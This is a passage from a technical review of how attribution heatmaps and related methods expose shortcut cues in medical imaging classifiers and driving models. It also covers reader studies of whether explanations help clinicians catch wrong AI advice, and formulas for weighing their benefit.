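If the maps fall into $k$ groups that have nothing in common, exactly $k$ of these eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so $k$ eigenvalues are close to zero and the next one is clearly larger. For example, eigenvalues of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.35 and 0.41 would suggest four groups. The analyst then looks at examples from each group to work out what they share.

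Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For an older type of classifier that is not a neural network, the horse maps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner of the picture, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing it. Cutting out the tag lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

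The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual maps. The clustering was more impressive on a neural network trained on the same photographs, because it revealed a shortcut they had missed when they looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes. The software had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue. The network had learned to treat blue borders as evidence of an aeroplane, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

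This is the clearest case of attributions revealing a cue that nobody suspected, but it comes from photographs. Chest X-rays should suit the method in one respect, because patients stand in roughly the same position and a corner marker will appear in the same place. Drains are likely to be harder because they enter the chest at different points and curve in different ways, so their maps could be scattered over many groups. If the maps misrepresent what the model uses, the groups will too, even when the maps in a group closely match.

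### What heatmaps miss

Some cues cover the whole image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into a grid of 49 regions, the second network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of an average of 35.7 regions. A map of that decision is bright nearly everywhere. To make the metal token stand out, the researchers had to subtract the average brightness from the map, which hid the more general signal. That signal could have come from the scanner, image processing or file compression.

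At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from the emergency department or a ward. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the colour scheme as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images themselves.

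Other misleading cues lie in the same place as the disease. A COVID-19 model's map would highlight the lungs in the same way whether the network had responded to infection or to a difference in exposure that made the lungs look paler in one hospital's images.

Generated images can help with both problems. DeGrave and colleagues trained one network, $G$, to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and another, $F$, to do the reverse. Two more networks tried to tell the generated images from real ones. To stop the generators from inventing a new patient each time, the training penalised any difference between an image and the same image after a round trip:

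$$\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

Here $x$ is a negative X-ray and $y$ is a positive one. To make an X-ray look positive, the generator clouded the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19. It also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. A radiologist can describe these changes in words, which is often impossible with a coloured patch on a heatmap.

However, this generator learns how the two sets of images differ, and the classifier may use only some of those differences. The researchers checked that their classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, which shows that the changes together were enough to alter the decision. An auditor would still have to test the markers and the lungs separately.

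### Testing on subgroups and new hospitals instead

A hospital might reasonably skip the heatmaps, since external tests and subgroup comparisons exposed so many of these problems. Testing a model at a new hospital requires no access to the model's weights and measures the performance the buyer cares about. Zech and colleagues call heatmaps inexact and recommend testing at varied hospitals.

But an external test can't detect a shortcut that works everywhere. Hospitals all over the world treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that detects drains could pass at all of them. Zech and colleagues make this point themselves. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals not used in training. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the training and the test hospitals, some of the accuracy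 measured in the external test still comes from a shortcut.

A fall in accuracy isn't always caused by a shortcut. Chapagai and colleagues' networks stopped detecting edema at Stanford mainly because of the threshold. External datasets can also be too small to settle the question. Indiana's had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the pooled network's AUROC there ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

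Subgroup testing does reveal a network's reliance on drains, provided someone thinks to label them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of choosing subgroups. In one, a specialist lists them in advance, which is thorough but limited to what she already knows. On hip X-rays, this method showed that a network that detected 98.1% of fractures overall found only 90.0% of the subtle ones. That weakness involves no misleading cue, and a search for suspicious heatmaps would probably miss it. In another of the three, a specialist studies the network's errors, which is how the radiologist found the drains.

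The third way is to cluster images by the network's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error one, so an auditor would probably have spotted the pattern. On X-rays of limbs, the same method barely separated images with metal implants from the rest. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why such clustering can fail. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so differences in how an image was acquired may not show up in the internal features even when they reduce accuracy. Hospital records seldom list these differences, so sorting patients by recorded attributes misses them too.

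Auditors can also test large models without attributions. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images in words, and reports failures on particular findings that are not visible in the average accuracy. The public labels came from written reports, and some positive labels belong to patients who had already been treated, so the researchers repeated the main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so that harder cases in one group would not be mistaken for bias. To use an attribution, an auditor would first have to reduce the model's answer to a number, such as the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no".

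I think it makes sense to run the external and subgroup tests first, then use attributions to suggest further subgroups. If a heatmap highlights drains, the auditor has a reason to label them and can then compare results with and without drains to measure how much they affect the model's performance. Only DeGrave and colleagues call explanations a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence supports requiring some search for shortcuts that external tests miss, but having a radiologist review the model's errors might meet that requirement as well as a heatmap would.

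### Repairing or restricting the model

The right repair depends on how the cue got into the data. Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia in the training data, so recognising the hospital no longer helped the network predict pneumonia. The AUROC fell on the training hospitals' images, but the balanced network did better in Indiana. An auditor should therefore judge a repair on data in which the shortcut no longer works.

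Erasing the cue is quicker but only works when the cue is a separate object. Masking the metal token would not have stopped a network from recognising the hospital, because most other parts of the image also identified it. Training a network to ignore the source fails for the early COVID-19 datasets. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, so a network that could not distinguish the sources could not predict the labels. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting new images that match the patients the model will serve, and training on a more specific target, such as how severe the signs of disease are on the X-ray.

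Restricting the model's use is the easier fix when staff control the cue. The skin-marking researchers advise doctors not to use ink on lesions they plan to photograph for the network. That works if everybody remembers, and automatic cropping would be a useful backup. Restricting the collapsed-lung network makes little sense because it performs well on patients with drains, whose doctors already know about the collapse. The developer therefore has to retrain it with many more untreated cases or abandon it.

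A retrained network may replace the old shortcut with one that was previously less useful, such as the wires of a heart monitor. The auditor should therefore repeat the whole audit on the retrained network, starting with new errors and maps.

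## Clinicians using explanations to catch a wrong diagnosis

Even a model that passes an audit will misdiagnose some patients, and hospitals usually rely on the doctor using it to notice these errors. An explanation should help the doctor do this in four steps.

1. Read the scan and form an opinion.
2. Look at the model's answer.
3. Look at the explanation and judge whether the model used sensible evidence.
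4. Accept the answer if it did, and reject it if it didn't.

Checking a diagnosis by its explanation works only if explanations tend to look wrong when the diagnosis is wrong and right when it is right. A network that looks for collapsed lungs can give a right or wrong answer with either kind of explanation.

| | Explanation looks sensible | Explanation looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The heatmap marks the edge of a collapsed lung, and the doctor accepts a correct report | The lung has collapsed but the heatmap marks the drain, so the doctor rejects a correct report |
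| Wrong answer | The network mistakes a fold of skin for the lung edge and the heatmap marks the fold, so the doctor accepts an error | The lung is healthy and the heatmap marks the drain, so the doctor catches an error |

Researchers call it over-reliance when a doctor follows wrong advice and under-reliance when she rejects correct advice. An explanation that makes doctors more suspicious of all advice will reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, so a study that measures only one of them can't show whether checking explanations is worthwhile.

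### How closely heatmaps match radiologists' markings

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared the areas that seven attribution methods highlighted on chest X-rays with the areas that radiologists had outlined. To see how closely experts agree, they had other radiologists mark the same findings. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

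This makes the third step of the check difficult, because a correct report can easily come with a map that looks wrong. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, the map's brightest point often fell outside the finding. A doctor who rejected a report whenever this happened could reject many correct ones.

Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. This partly supports the check, since networks are usually wrong more often when their confidence is low. It also suggests that the most confident errors may come with the tidiest maps. But a healthy lung has no finding to outline, so comparing maps with outlines can't show what maps look like for false alarms. To learn how doctors react to false alarms, researchers have to give them wrong advice on purpose.

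### Deliberately biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model's diagnosis is wrong. In the study, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. They received advice from a standard model for some cases and from deliberately biased models for others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps explaining the advice, and those for the biased models highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

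Without any advice, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed.

| Advice | Answer only | Answer and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Conditions favoured the check because the explanations for the wrong answers did look wrong, but the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps might have helped moderately or not at all, but they clearly did not bring the participants back to 73%.

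Radiologists would probably catch more of the wrong diagnoses than these participants did. Few of the participants were imaging specialists, and some may not have known that a heatmap over the wrong part of the chest is a sign that the diagnosis may be wrong.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

Wrong advice from an AI can mislead radiologists when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

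Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested whether explanations make radiologists less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions. They asked 92 radiologists to grade both breasts in each of 15 mammograms, and made 8 of the 30 AI suggestions wrong. One group saw only the suggestions. A second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. The radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly after a correct suggestion and 28% after a wrong one, and their errors did not differ significantly between the three groups. Warning other radiologists about the pitfalls of AI in a short video made no significant difference either.

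The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. Most often, in 52% of cases, they opened the heatmap before the suggestion. A radiologist who does this has no suggestion to check yet and is using the heatmap to decide where to look in the mammogram.

A senior radiologist, not a network, drew these heatmaps by marking the area that seemed most likely to be abnormal. Such a map can look sensible whether the advice is right or wrong, so it does little to help the reader spot an error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a plausible heatmap doesn't protect radiologists from wrong advice, but weaker evidence about faithful maps that would expose a network's shortcut.

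The radiologists also often erred when they rejected a suggestion, giving a wrong grade 70% of the time. The reported percentages imply that the average radiologist made about 4.8 errors after the 22 correct suggestions and 5.8 after the 8 wrong ones. Errors were much more likely after a wrong suggestion, but correct suggestions were so common that almost as many errors followed them. Overall, the radiologists were right 64% of the time and the suggestions were right 73% of the time, so the radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion.

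### Heatmaps computed from a real network

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) used real attributions in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. They had trained a network to identify, from photographs, five genetic syndromes that give children recognisable facial features. They showed 31 medical geneticists 18 photographs, 12 that the network had classified correctly and 6 that it had classified incorrectly. Each geneticist made a diagnosis, saw the network's answer and could then change their diagnosis. Thirteen of them also saw a heatmap from DeepLIFT and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

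| Change after seeing the advice | Answer only | Answer and attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the network was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when the network was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence when the network was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the network was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong answers from the network lowered the geneticists' accuracy by about the same amount with or without attributions. The only encouraging difference is in the last row, where geneticists who saw the attributions lost slightly more confidence, rated on a five-point scale, when the network was wrong. The groups were small, so this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the geneticists may have sensed a problem without knowing the right diagnosis, and a hospital could send the cases they doubt to a second reader.

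*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a test of radiographers using a network that Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had trained to detect abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. The network did well on images from the collection used in its development, but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. The researchers showed some of these examinations to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, with a Grad-CAM heatmap first and then the network's answer. This feedback generally improved accuracy when the network was right, but not when it was wrong. The participants' stated trust in the system fell during the study, so they had apparently noticed that something was wrong with it, but this did not help them identify which answers to reject.

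### Brain haemorrhage and the cost of rejecting good advice

Explanations can also help by persuading doctors to accept correct advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 doctors and trainees whether head CT scans showed bleeding inside the skull. Everyone read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with its answer, and once with its answer and annotations on the scan. Rejecting the AI's correct answers harmed their accuracy more than accepting its wrong ones. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct answers and improved accuracy, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

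Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises what appears to be the same trial, as published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty expert radiologists and 75 novices took part, and the advice was wrong in 20% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, compared with reading the scan without AI. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time.

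This figure combines the effect of the annotations with the effect of being told the right answer, and it covers only cases in which there was no error to catch, so it doesn't show that the annotations help doctors catch errors. The word "annotations" could also refer to outlines of the suspected bleeding rather than attributions. An outline is useful because the doctor can check inside it for blood herself, but this check doesn't show her what else in the scan may have influenced the network.

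Under-reliance may have done more harm partly because the advice was right four times as often as it was wrong, which gave the doctors four times as many chances to reject it mistakenly. A worse model could have reversed the result. But *Calibrating Reliance* also found that ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice. Its simulations covered six diagnostic settings and more than 300 medical professionals, who gave their own answers before seeing the model's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and their rate of appropriate reliance on it was well below 50%.

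### Explanations that agree with experts

Other studies test explanations designed to resemble a doctor's reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a network on features that dermatologists had marked in pictures of skin lesions. For each new lesion, the network lists the features it detects and shows where they are. The researchers asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images, first with only the network's diagnosis and later with its explanations too. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of melanomas detected and the percentage of moles correctly cleared, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

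Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so this is roughly one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. They saw the same images in both phases, always with the explanations the second time, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Eye tracking showed they looked back and forth more when they disagreed with the AI. This suggests they took disagreements seriously, but we can't tell from this whether the explanations helped them settle disagreements correctly.

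In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) explained a network that recommends insulin doses, using a relative of Shapley values that also scores pairs of inputs. After three specialists reviewed the explanations, the researchers added rules to keep them consistent with medical knowledge. The share of explanation items that experts judged completely correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

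This can hide the errors that the check is meant to find. In one example, a patient's insulin dose before lunch had gone down from 6 to 3 units, and his blood sugar after lunch had gone up. That combination calls for more insulin, but the original explanation gave it a negative contribution to the recommended dose. The new rules made the contribution positive, but they changed only the explanation, so the network still recommended the same doses. If the original explanation was faithful, the researchers had removed a sign of a possible error in the network. Similarly, a rule that explanations must show asthma raising the risk of death would have hidden the error that doctors found in the pneumonia model.

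He and colleagues tested the system with eight clinicians and 40 cases. The clinicians' doses differed from those recommended by an expert panel by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the network's dose and 0.89 when they also saw explanations. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

They also ran ten cases in which they secretly shuffled the explanations, giving each input the contribution of another, but left the recommended doses unchanged. The system's benefit, measured by a score that combines accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became negative, and junior doctors were especially vulnerable. So the clinicians did pay attention to the explanations. But a nonsensical explanation doesn't make a good dose worse, so anyone who moved away from a good dose was reacting to a false warning. The combined score doesn't show how often clinicians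 did this and how often they only became less confident.

### Accuracy, confidence and trust

Doctors often say they like the explanations when asked, but their answers reveal little about how many errors they catch. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but the effect on their decisions was less clear. Several studies found better results for explanations that show similar past cases or name medical concepts. The review rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and the insulin study would get the same rating.

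In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation on the glioma grading task*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the network's answer and 88.5% with the answer and a heatmap. The answer therefore accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points of improvement. The researchers had compared 16 attribution methods and chosen SmoothGrad because it reflected the network's decisions best, so the heatmap's small effect is less likely to be due to a careless choice of method.

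A doctor's confidence can rise much more clearly than her accuracy. In the insulin study, confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the recommended dose and 8.49 with explanations. Higher confidence is good if the doctor is right, but it may stop her from asking a colleague if she is wrong.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 primary care physicians with 623 lay people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The explanations included heatmaps, similar images and text from a large language model. The physicians did best when they saw only the prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). Every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the model more. The text was particularly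 persuasive and raised their confidence even when the model was wrong. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu warns that explanations which help experts can mislead beginners.

Fluent text can also mislead health professionals. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 of them on chest X-rays, with both correct and incorrect advice. Written explanations caused significant over-reliance, but adding heatmaps to the text reduced it. Well-written text can sound right on its own, and a heatmap may help by giving the reader something specific to compare with the image. This is one of the better results for heatmaps, but it shows only that they can reduce the over-reliance caused by another explanation.

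HospiMedica reports that people in the study by Xu and colleagues relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. In the four-step check, doctors read the scan first, but most software doesn't enforce this order. A hospital could require them to enter a provisional diagnosis before the model's answer appears.

### False reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors should not use these explanations to judge individual decisions. Suppose a heatmap for pneumonia highlights the lower part of the right lung. That area may contain cloudy tissue, the border of the heart, blood vessels, and differences in brightness that only a computer would detect. The map doesn't show which of these the network used. A doctor who sees cloudy tissue there will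 tend to assume that the network used it, and feel reassured. But her reassurance comes from her own reading of the scan, which she had before she looked at the map.

They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors study how a model behaves across many cases. For decisions about individual patients, they recommend relying on thorough testing of the model, including at other hospitals.

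Testing measures a model's average accuracy. If the model is right for 95% of patients, the doctor still doesn't know whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that a heatmap usually doesn't help her find out.

That argument applies mainly to maps that look right, since a faithful map that marks a drain still shows that the model decided for a bad reason. A strange map therefore gives a doctor reason to read the scan again, but a sensible map should not make her more confident. Following this rule takes discipline, and the clinicians in the biased-model experiment mostly failed to act on strange maps. HospiMedica reports that people in the study by Xu and colleagues did better than the AI on images with unusual features or unrelated objects, so doctors may notice a misleading object more reliably by looking at the scan than at the map.

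Another possible answer to Ghassemi and colleagues is to use more informative explanations than heatmaps. The dermatology network lists the features it has detected, and a doctor can check whether they are there, but she still has to trust that the diagnosis depended on them.

### What a hospital should measure

A hospital that counts this check as human oversight should find out how often it works. It can start by testing whether strange-looking heatmaps are a sign of errors. Radiologists look at heatmaps from old cases and rate how strange each one looks, without knowing whether the model was right. The hospital then calculates the AUROC of these ratings for picking out the model's errors. A value near 0.5 means that strange heatmaps are no more common among errors than among correct predictions, so there is no point in training doctors to look for them. The hospital should also calculate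 the AUROC of the model's own confidence, which might be a better warning and takes none of the doctor's time.

If the ratings do pick out errors, the next step is a reader study with three conditions: no AI, the model's answer, and the answer with its explanation. Comparing only the first and last would not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. Each doctor should see the conditions in random order, with several weeks between readings of the same case. The hospital should report doctors' accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, along with their confidence and reading time.

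The effect on patients then depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose doctors read $N$ cases and the model is wrong in a fraction $e$ of them. Compared with seeing the answer alone, the explanation makes doctors catch an additional fraction $c$ of the wrong answers and reject an additional fraction $r$ of the correct ones. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the number of extra correct decisions is

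$$B = N\,[\,e\,c - (1-e)\,r\,]$$

In a hypothetical example, one explanation makes doctors more suspicious, so the share of the network's wrong answers they catch rises by 20 percentage points, but the share of its correct answers they reject also rises by 3 points. Another explanation reassures them, and those shares fall by 10 and 5 points, respectively.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 cases | Explanation that raises suspicion | Explanation that reassures |
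|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 − 27 = −7 | −10 + 45 = +35 |
| 200 | 40 − 24 = +16 | −20 + 40 = +20 |
| 400 | 80 − 18 = +62 | −40 + 30 = −10 |

When 100 of the model's 1,000 answers are wrong, the explanation that catches errors makes the doctors less accurate overall, because it also makes them doubt the 900 correct answers. It improves their accuracy only when the model is wrong more than 13% of the time. The reassuring explanation helps more when the model is accurate, even though it lets more errors through. This may be what happened in the haemorrhage trial. So a hospital that sees accuracy rise after adding explanations can't conclude that its doctors have become better at catching errors.

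The same formula applies to the geneticists. Attributions raised their accuracy by 0.8 points when the network was wrong and lowered it by 4.4 points when the network was right. With a third of the network's answers wrong, as in that experiment, this comes to about 27 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 photographs, though the groups were too small to rule out a benefit.

Counting every mistake equally is rarely appropriate. In the first row of the table, suppose the 20 errors caught were 5 missed collapses and 15 false alarms, and the 27 correct answers rejected were 2 collapses and 25 healthy lungs. If missing a collapse is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the explanation prevents 40 units of harm and causes 35, so it is slightly beneficial even though it leads to more mistakes than it prevents. The hospital should agree on these weights before it sees the results. It should also count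 the added time, since an extra 15 seconds per case adds up to more than four hours over 1,000 cases.

The error rate has to come from the hospital's own patients. Researchers include many wrong answers so that they have enough to analyse. The share was 27% in the mammography pilot, a third in the genetics study and 43% among the radiographers' examinations. A doctor who meets an error once a month may be less alert than one who meets several in an afternoon, so some sessions should contain long runs of correct advice before a wrong answer appears.

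Finally, the study has to be large enough to detect whether explanations make doctors reject more correct advice. Suppose doctors catch 28% of wrong answers without the explanation, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48%. The study then needs about 90 readings of wrong advice in each condition. Detecting a rise from 22% to 25% in the rejection of correct advice takes about 3,100 readings in each condition, and both numbers go up when the same doctors read many cases. A small pilot can easily detect the 20 extra errors that doctors catch but miss the 27 extra correct answers that they reject.

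## Finding what misled a driving model

Engineers do most checks of a driving model after the drive, by replaying the recording, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. A doctor, by contrast, can spend several minutes on a scan and ask a colleague about it.

### Who can check a driving decision

Engineers have the camera images, the car's speed and the path the model planned at each moment. They can run the model again with parts of the input removed, as often as they like. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test car to take over if it makes a mistake, has about a second to react. She can look at the road and brake, but she doesn't have time to study a heatmap. An explanation can only inform a passenger who has no controls.

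Short messages can still help a driver. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) used a simulated car that gave a message just before it braked by itself. Drivers performed poorly when the message only described the action ("The car is braking"). They performed better with messages that only gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and preferred them. Messages with both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the study shows that a correct reason can help but doesn't test reasons computed from a network.

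Most other studies measure trust. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) found that people trusted a simulated self-driving car more when it explained an action before taking it than when it explained afterwards. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in which some of the explanations were wrong. People rated the car's driving ability lower after wrong explanations, although it drove identically. The lower rating makes sense if the explanation reflects how the car made its decision, but not if a separate program wrote it, because the mistake is then in that program and not in the one driving the car.

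### How a driving decision differs from a scan

Suppose an engineer is investigating why an end-to-end model planned a path through a stationary trailer. She must first choose which moment to explain. There may have been no safe path left in the last second before the collision, so she would learn little about the original mistake from a plan made then. She should step back through the recording to the first plan that passes through the trailer. The last good plan before it is a natural baseline.

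The trailer probably appears in several cameras and several frames. If the model takes four frames from each of six cameras, its 24 images can be hidden or shown in about 16.8 million combinations. Treating each camera's four frames as one part reduces this to 64. It also avoids a misleading result, because hiding the trailer in one frame leaves it visible in the other three, and the path may not change even if the trailer matters. Similarly, covering one of two chest drains may not change a diagnosis.

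Many driving models receive the car's current speed, its last few positions and a route command such as "turn left" in addition to camera images. These inputs need their own attributions, because a heatmap of the camera images can't show that the model mostly extended its previous path.

Older self-driving systems use separate modules to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path. If such a system plans a path into a trailer, an engineer can replace the detector's output with the correct list of objects and run the planner again. If the new path avoids the trailer, the detector was at fault; if not, the planner has a problem of its own. An end-to-end model has no separate modules to test this way. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes the usual alternative as repeated rounds of changing the data and retraining, guided mainly by guesses.

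### Early work on steering networks

The first attributions for end-to-end driving explained a single number, the steering angle. Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, studied PilotNet, a convolutional network from the chip company NVIDIA that steered from a front camera. For each layer $l$, they averaged all the feature maps into one map $\bar{A}_l$. Starting at the last convolutional layer, they enlarged the map to the size of the layer below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the input image:

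$$M_l = \text{enlarge}(M_{l+1}) \odot \bar{A}_l$$

A pixel stays bright only if every layer responded to that part of the image. The maps highlighted lane markings, the edges of the road and other cars.

The formula doesn't include the steering angle, so a highlighted region could have no effect on the steering. The researchers tested this by shifting the highlighted regions sideways in the image and recording how the steering changed. This changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image did, while shifting only the background changed it much less. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions contained most of what PilotNet used to steer, though it doesn't separate the effect of a lane marking from that of a car beside it.

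Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the explanation into the network. Their network divides the image into a grid and gives each cell $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, where the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each cell's features $x_i$ by $\alpha_i$ and passes the results to the steering part of the network as one long list. The weights form an attention map when drawn over the image.

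A cell can have a high weight without affecting the steering much, because its features may carry no useful information. Kim and Canny grouped the bright areas into clusters, hid each cluster in turn, and measured how much worse the steering prediction got. They then removed the clusters that made little difference, which left simpler maps that highlighted only areas shown to affect the prediction. This method can still discard a real cause when two clusters contain the same evidence.

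### Copying the driver's last action

Many driving models learn to imitate the actions of human drivers in recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong with a car whose camera also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. It does well on recordings, but when it drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake.

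A model can have this problem and still score well on tests. For example, suppose a driver brakes once, for three seconds, during one minute of driving recorded at ten frames per second. A model that copies the driver's action from the previous frame would be useless as a driver, but it would be wrong on only 2 of the 600 frames, the ones where braking starts and stops, giving it an accuracy of 99.7%.

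The dashboard is an illustration, and the experiments used simple control tasks and video games. In the games, the researchers displayed the player's previous action on the screen. The imitating networks predicted the expert's actions better with it but played worse. To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then used a few trial runs or questions to an expert to find the subset that worked best. Trial runs are easy to do in a video game, but for a car they need a realistic simulator.

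Covering the dashboard doesn't solve the problem, because the car's recent speed contains much the same information as the brake light. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found this shortcut in vision-language models, which take in images and text and write text. They trained several versions on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real driving recordings. Each version wrote a planned path as coordinates, and some wrote their reasoning first. The scores below are for three-second plans and are out of 100. The open-loop score compares a plan with what the human driver did, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plans.

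| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, with written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route, without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images only, with written reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model that received no images scored as well on these measures as the models that did. Most cars continue roughly as before over three seconds, so a model can score well by predicting that the car will keep moving as it has been. The model without images would probably do worse than the others on a longer or more eventful test.

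Song and colleagues also falsified the motion input while leaving the images unchanged. They added a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed, and the end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average. That is more than twice as far as the added velocity alone would have carried the car. An engineer can run this test on any model that takes speed as an input, without retraining it or looking at its weights.

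### Splitting a planner's internal state into features

Motzkus and Bernhard examined the internals of two planners, GTRS and iPad, on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. Each planner predicts a score for each of many candidate paths and picks the best. GTRS predicts separate scores for criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

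Just before the scoring step, the planner summarises the scene and each candidate path in a list of numbers, $x$. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because each can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites $x$ as a list of features, $z$, most of which are zero for any given path, and then reconstructs $x$ from them:

$$z = \text{top}_k\big(E(x)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz, \qquad \text{error} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

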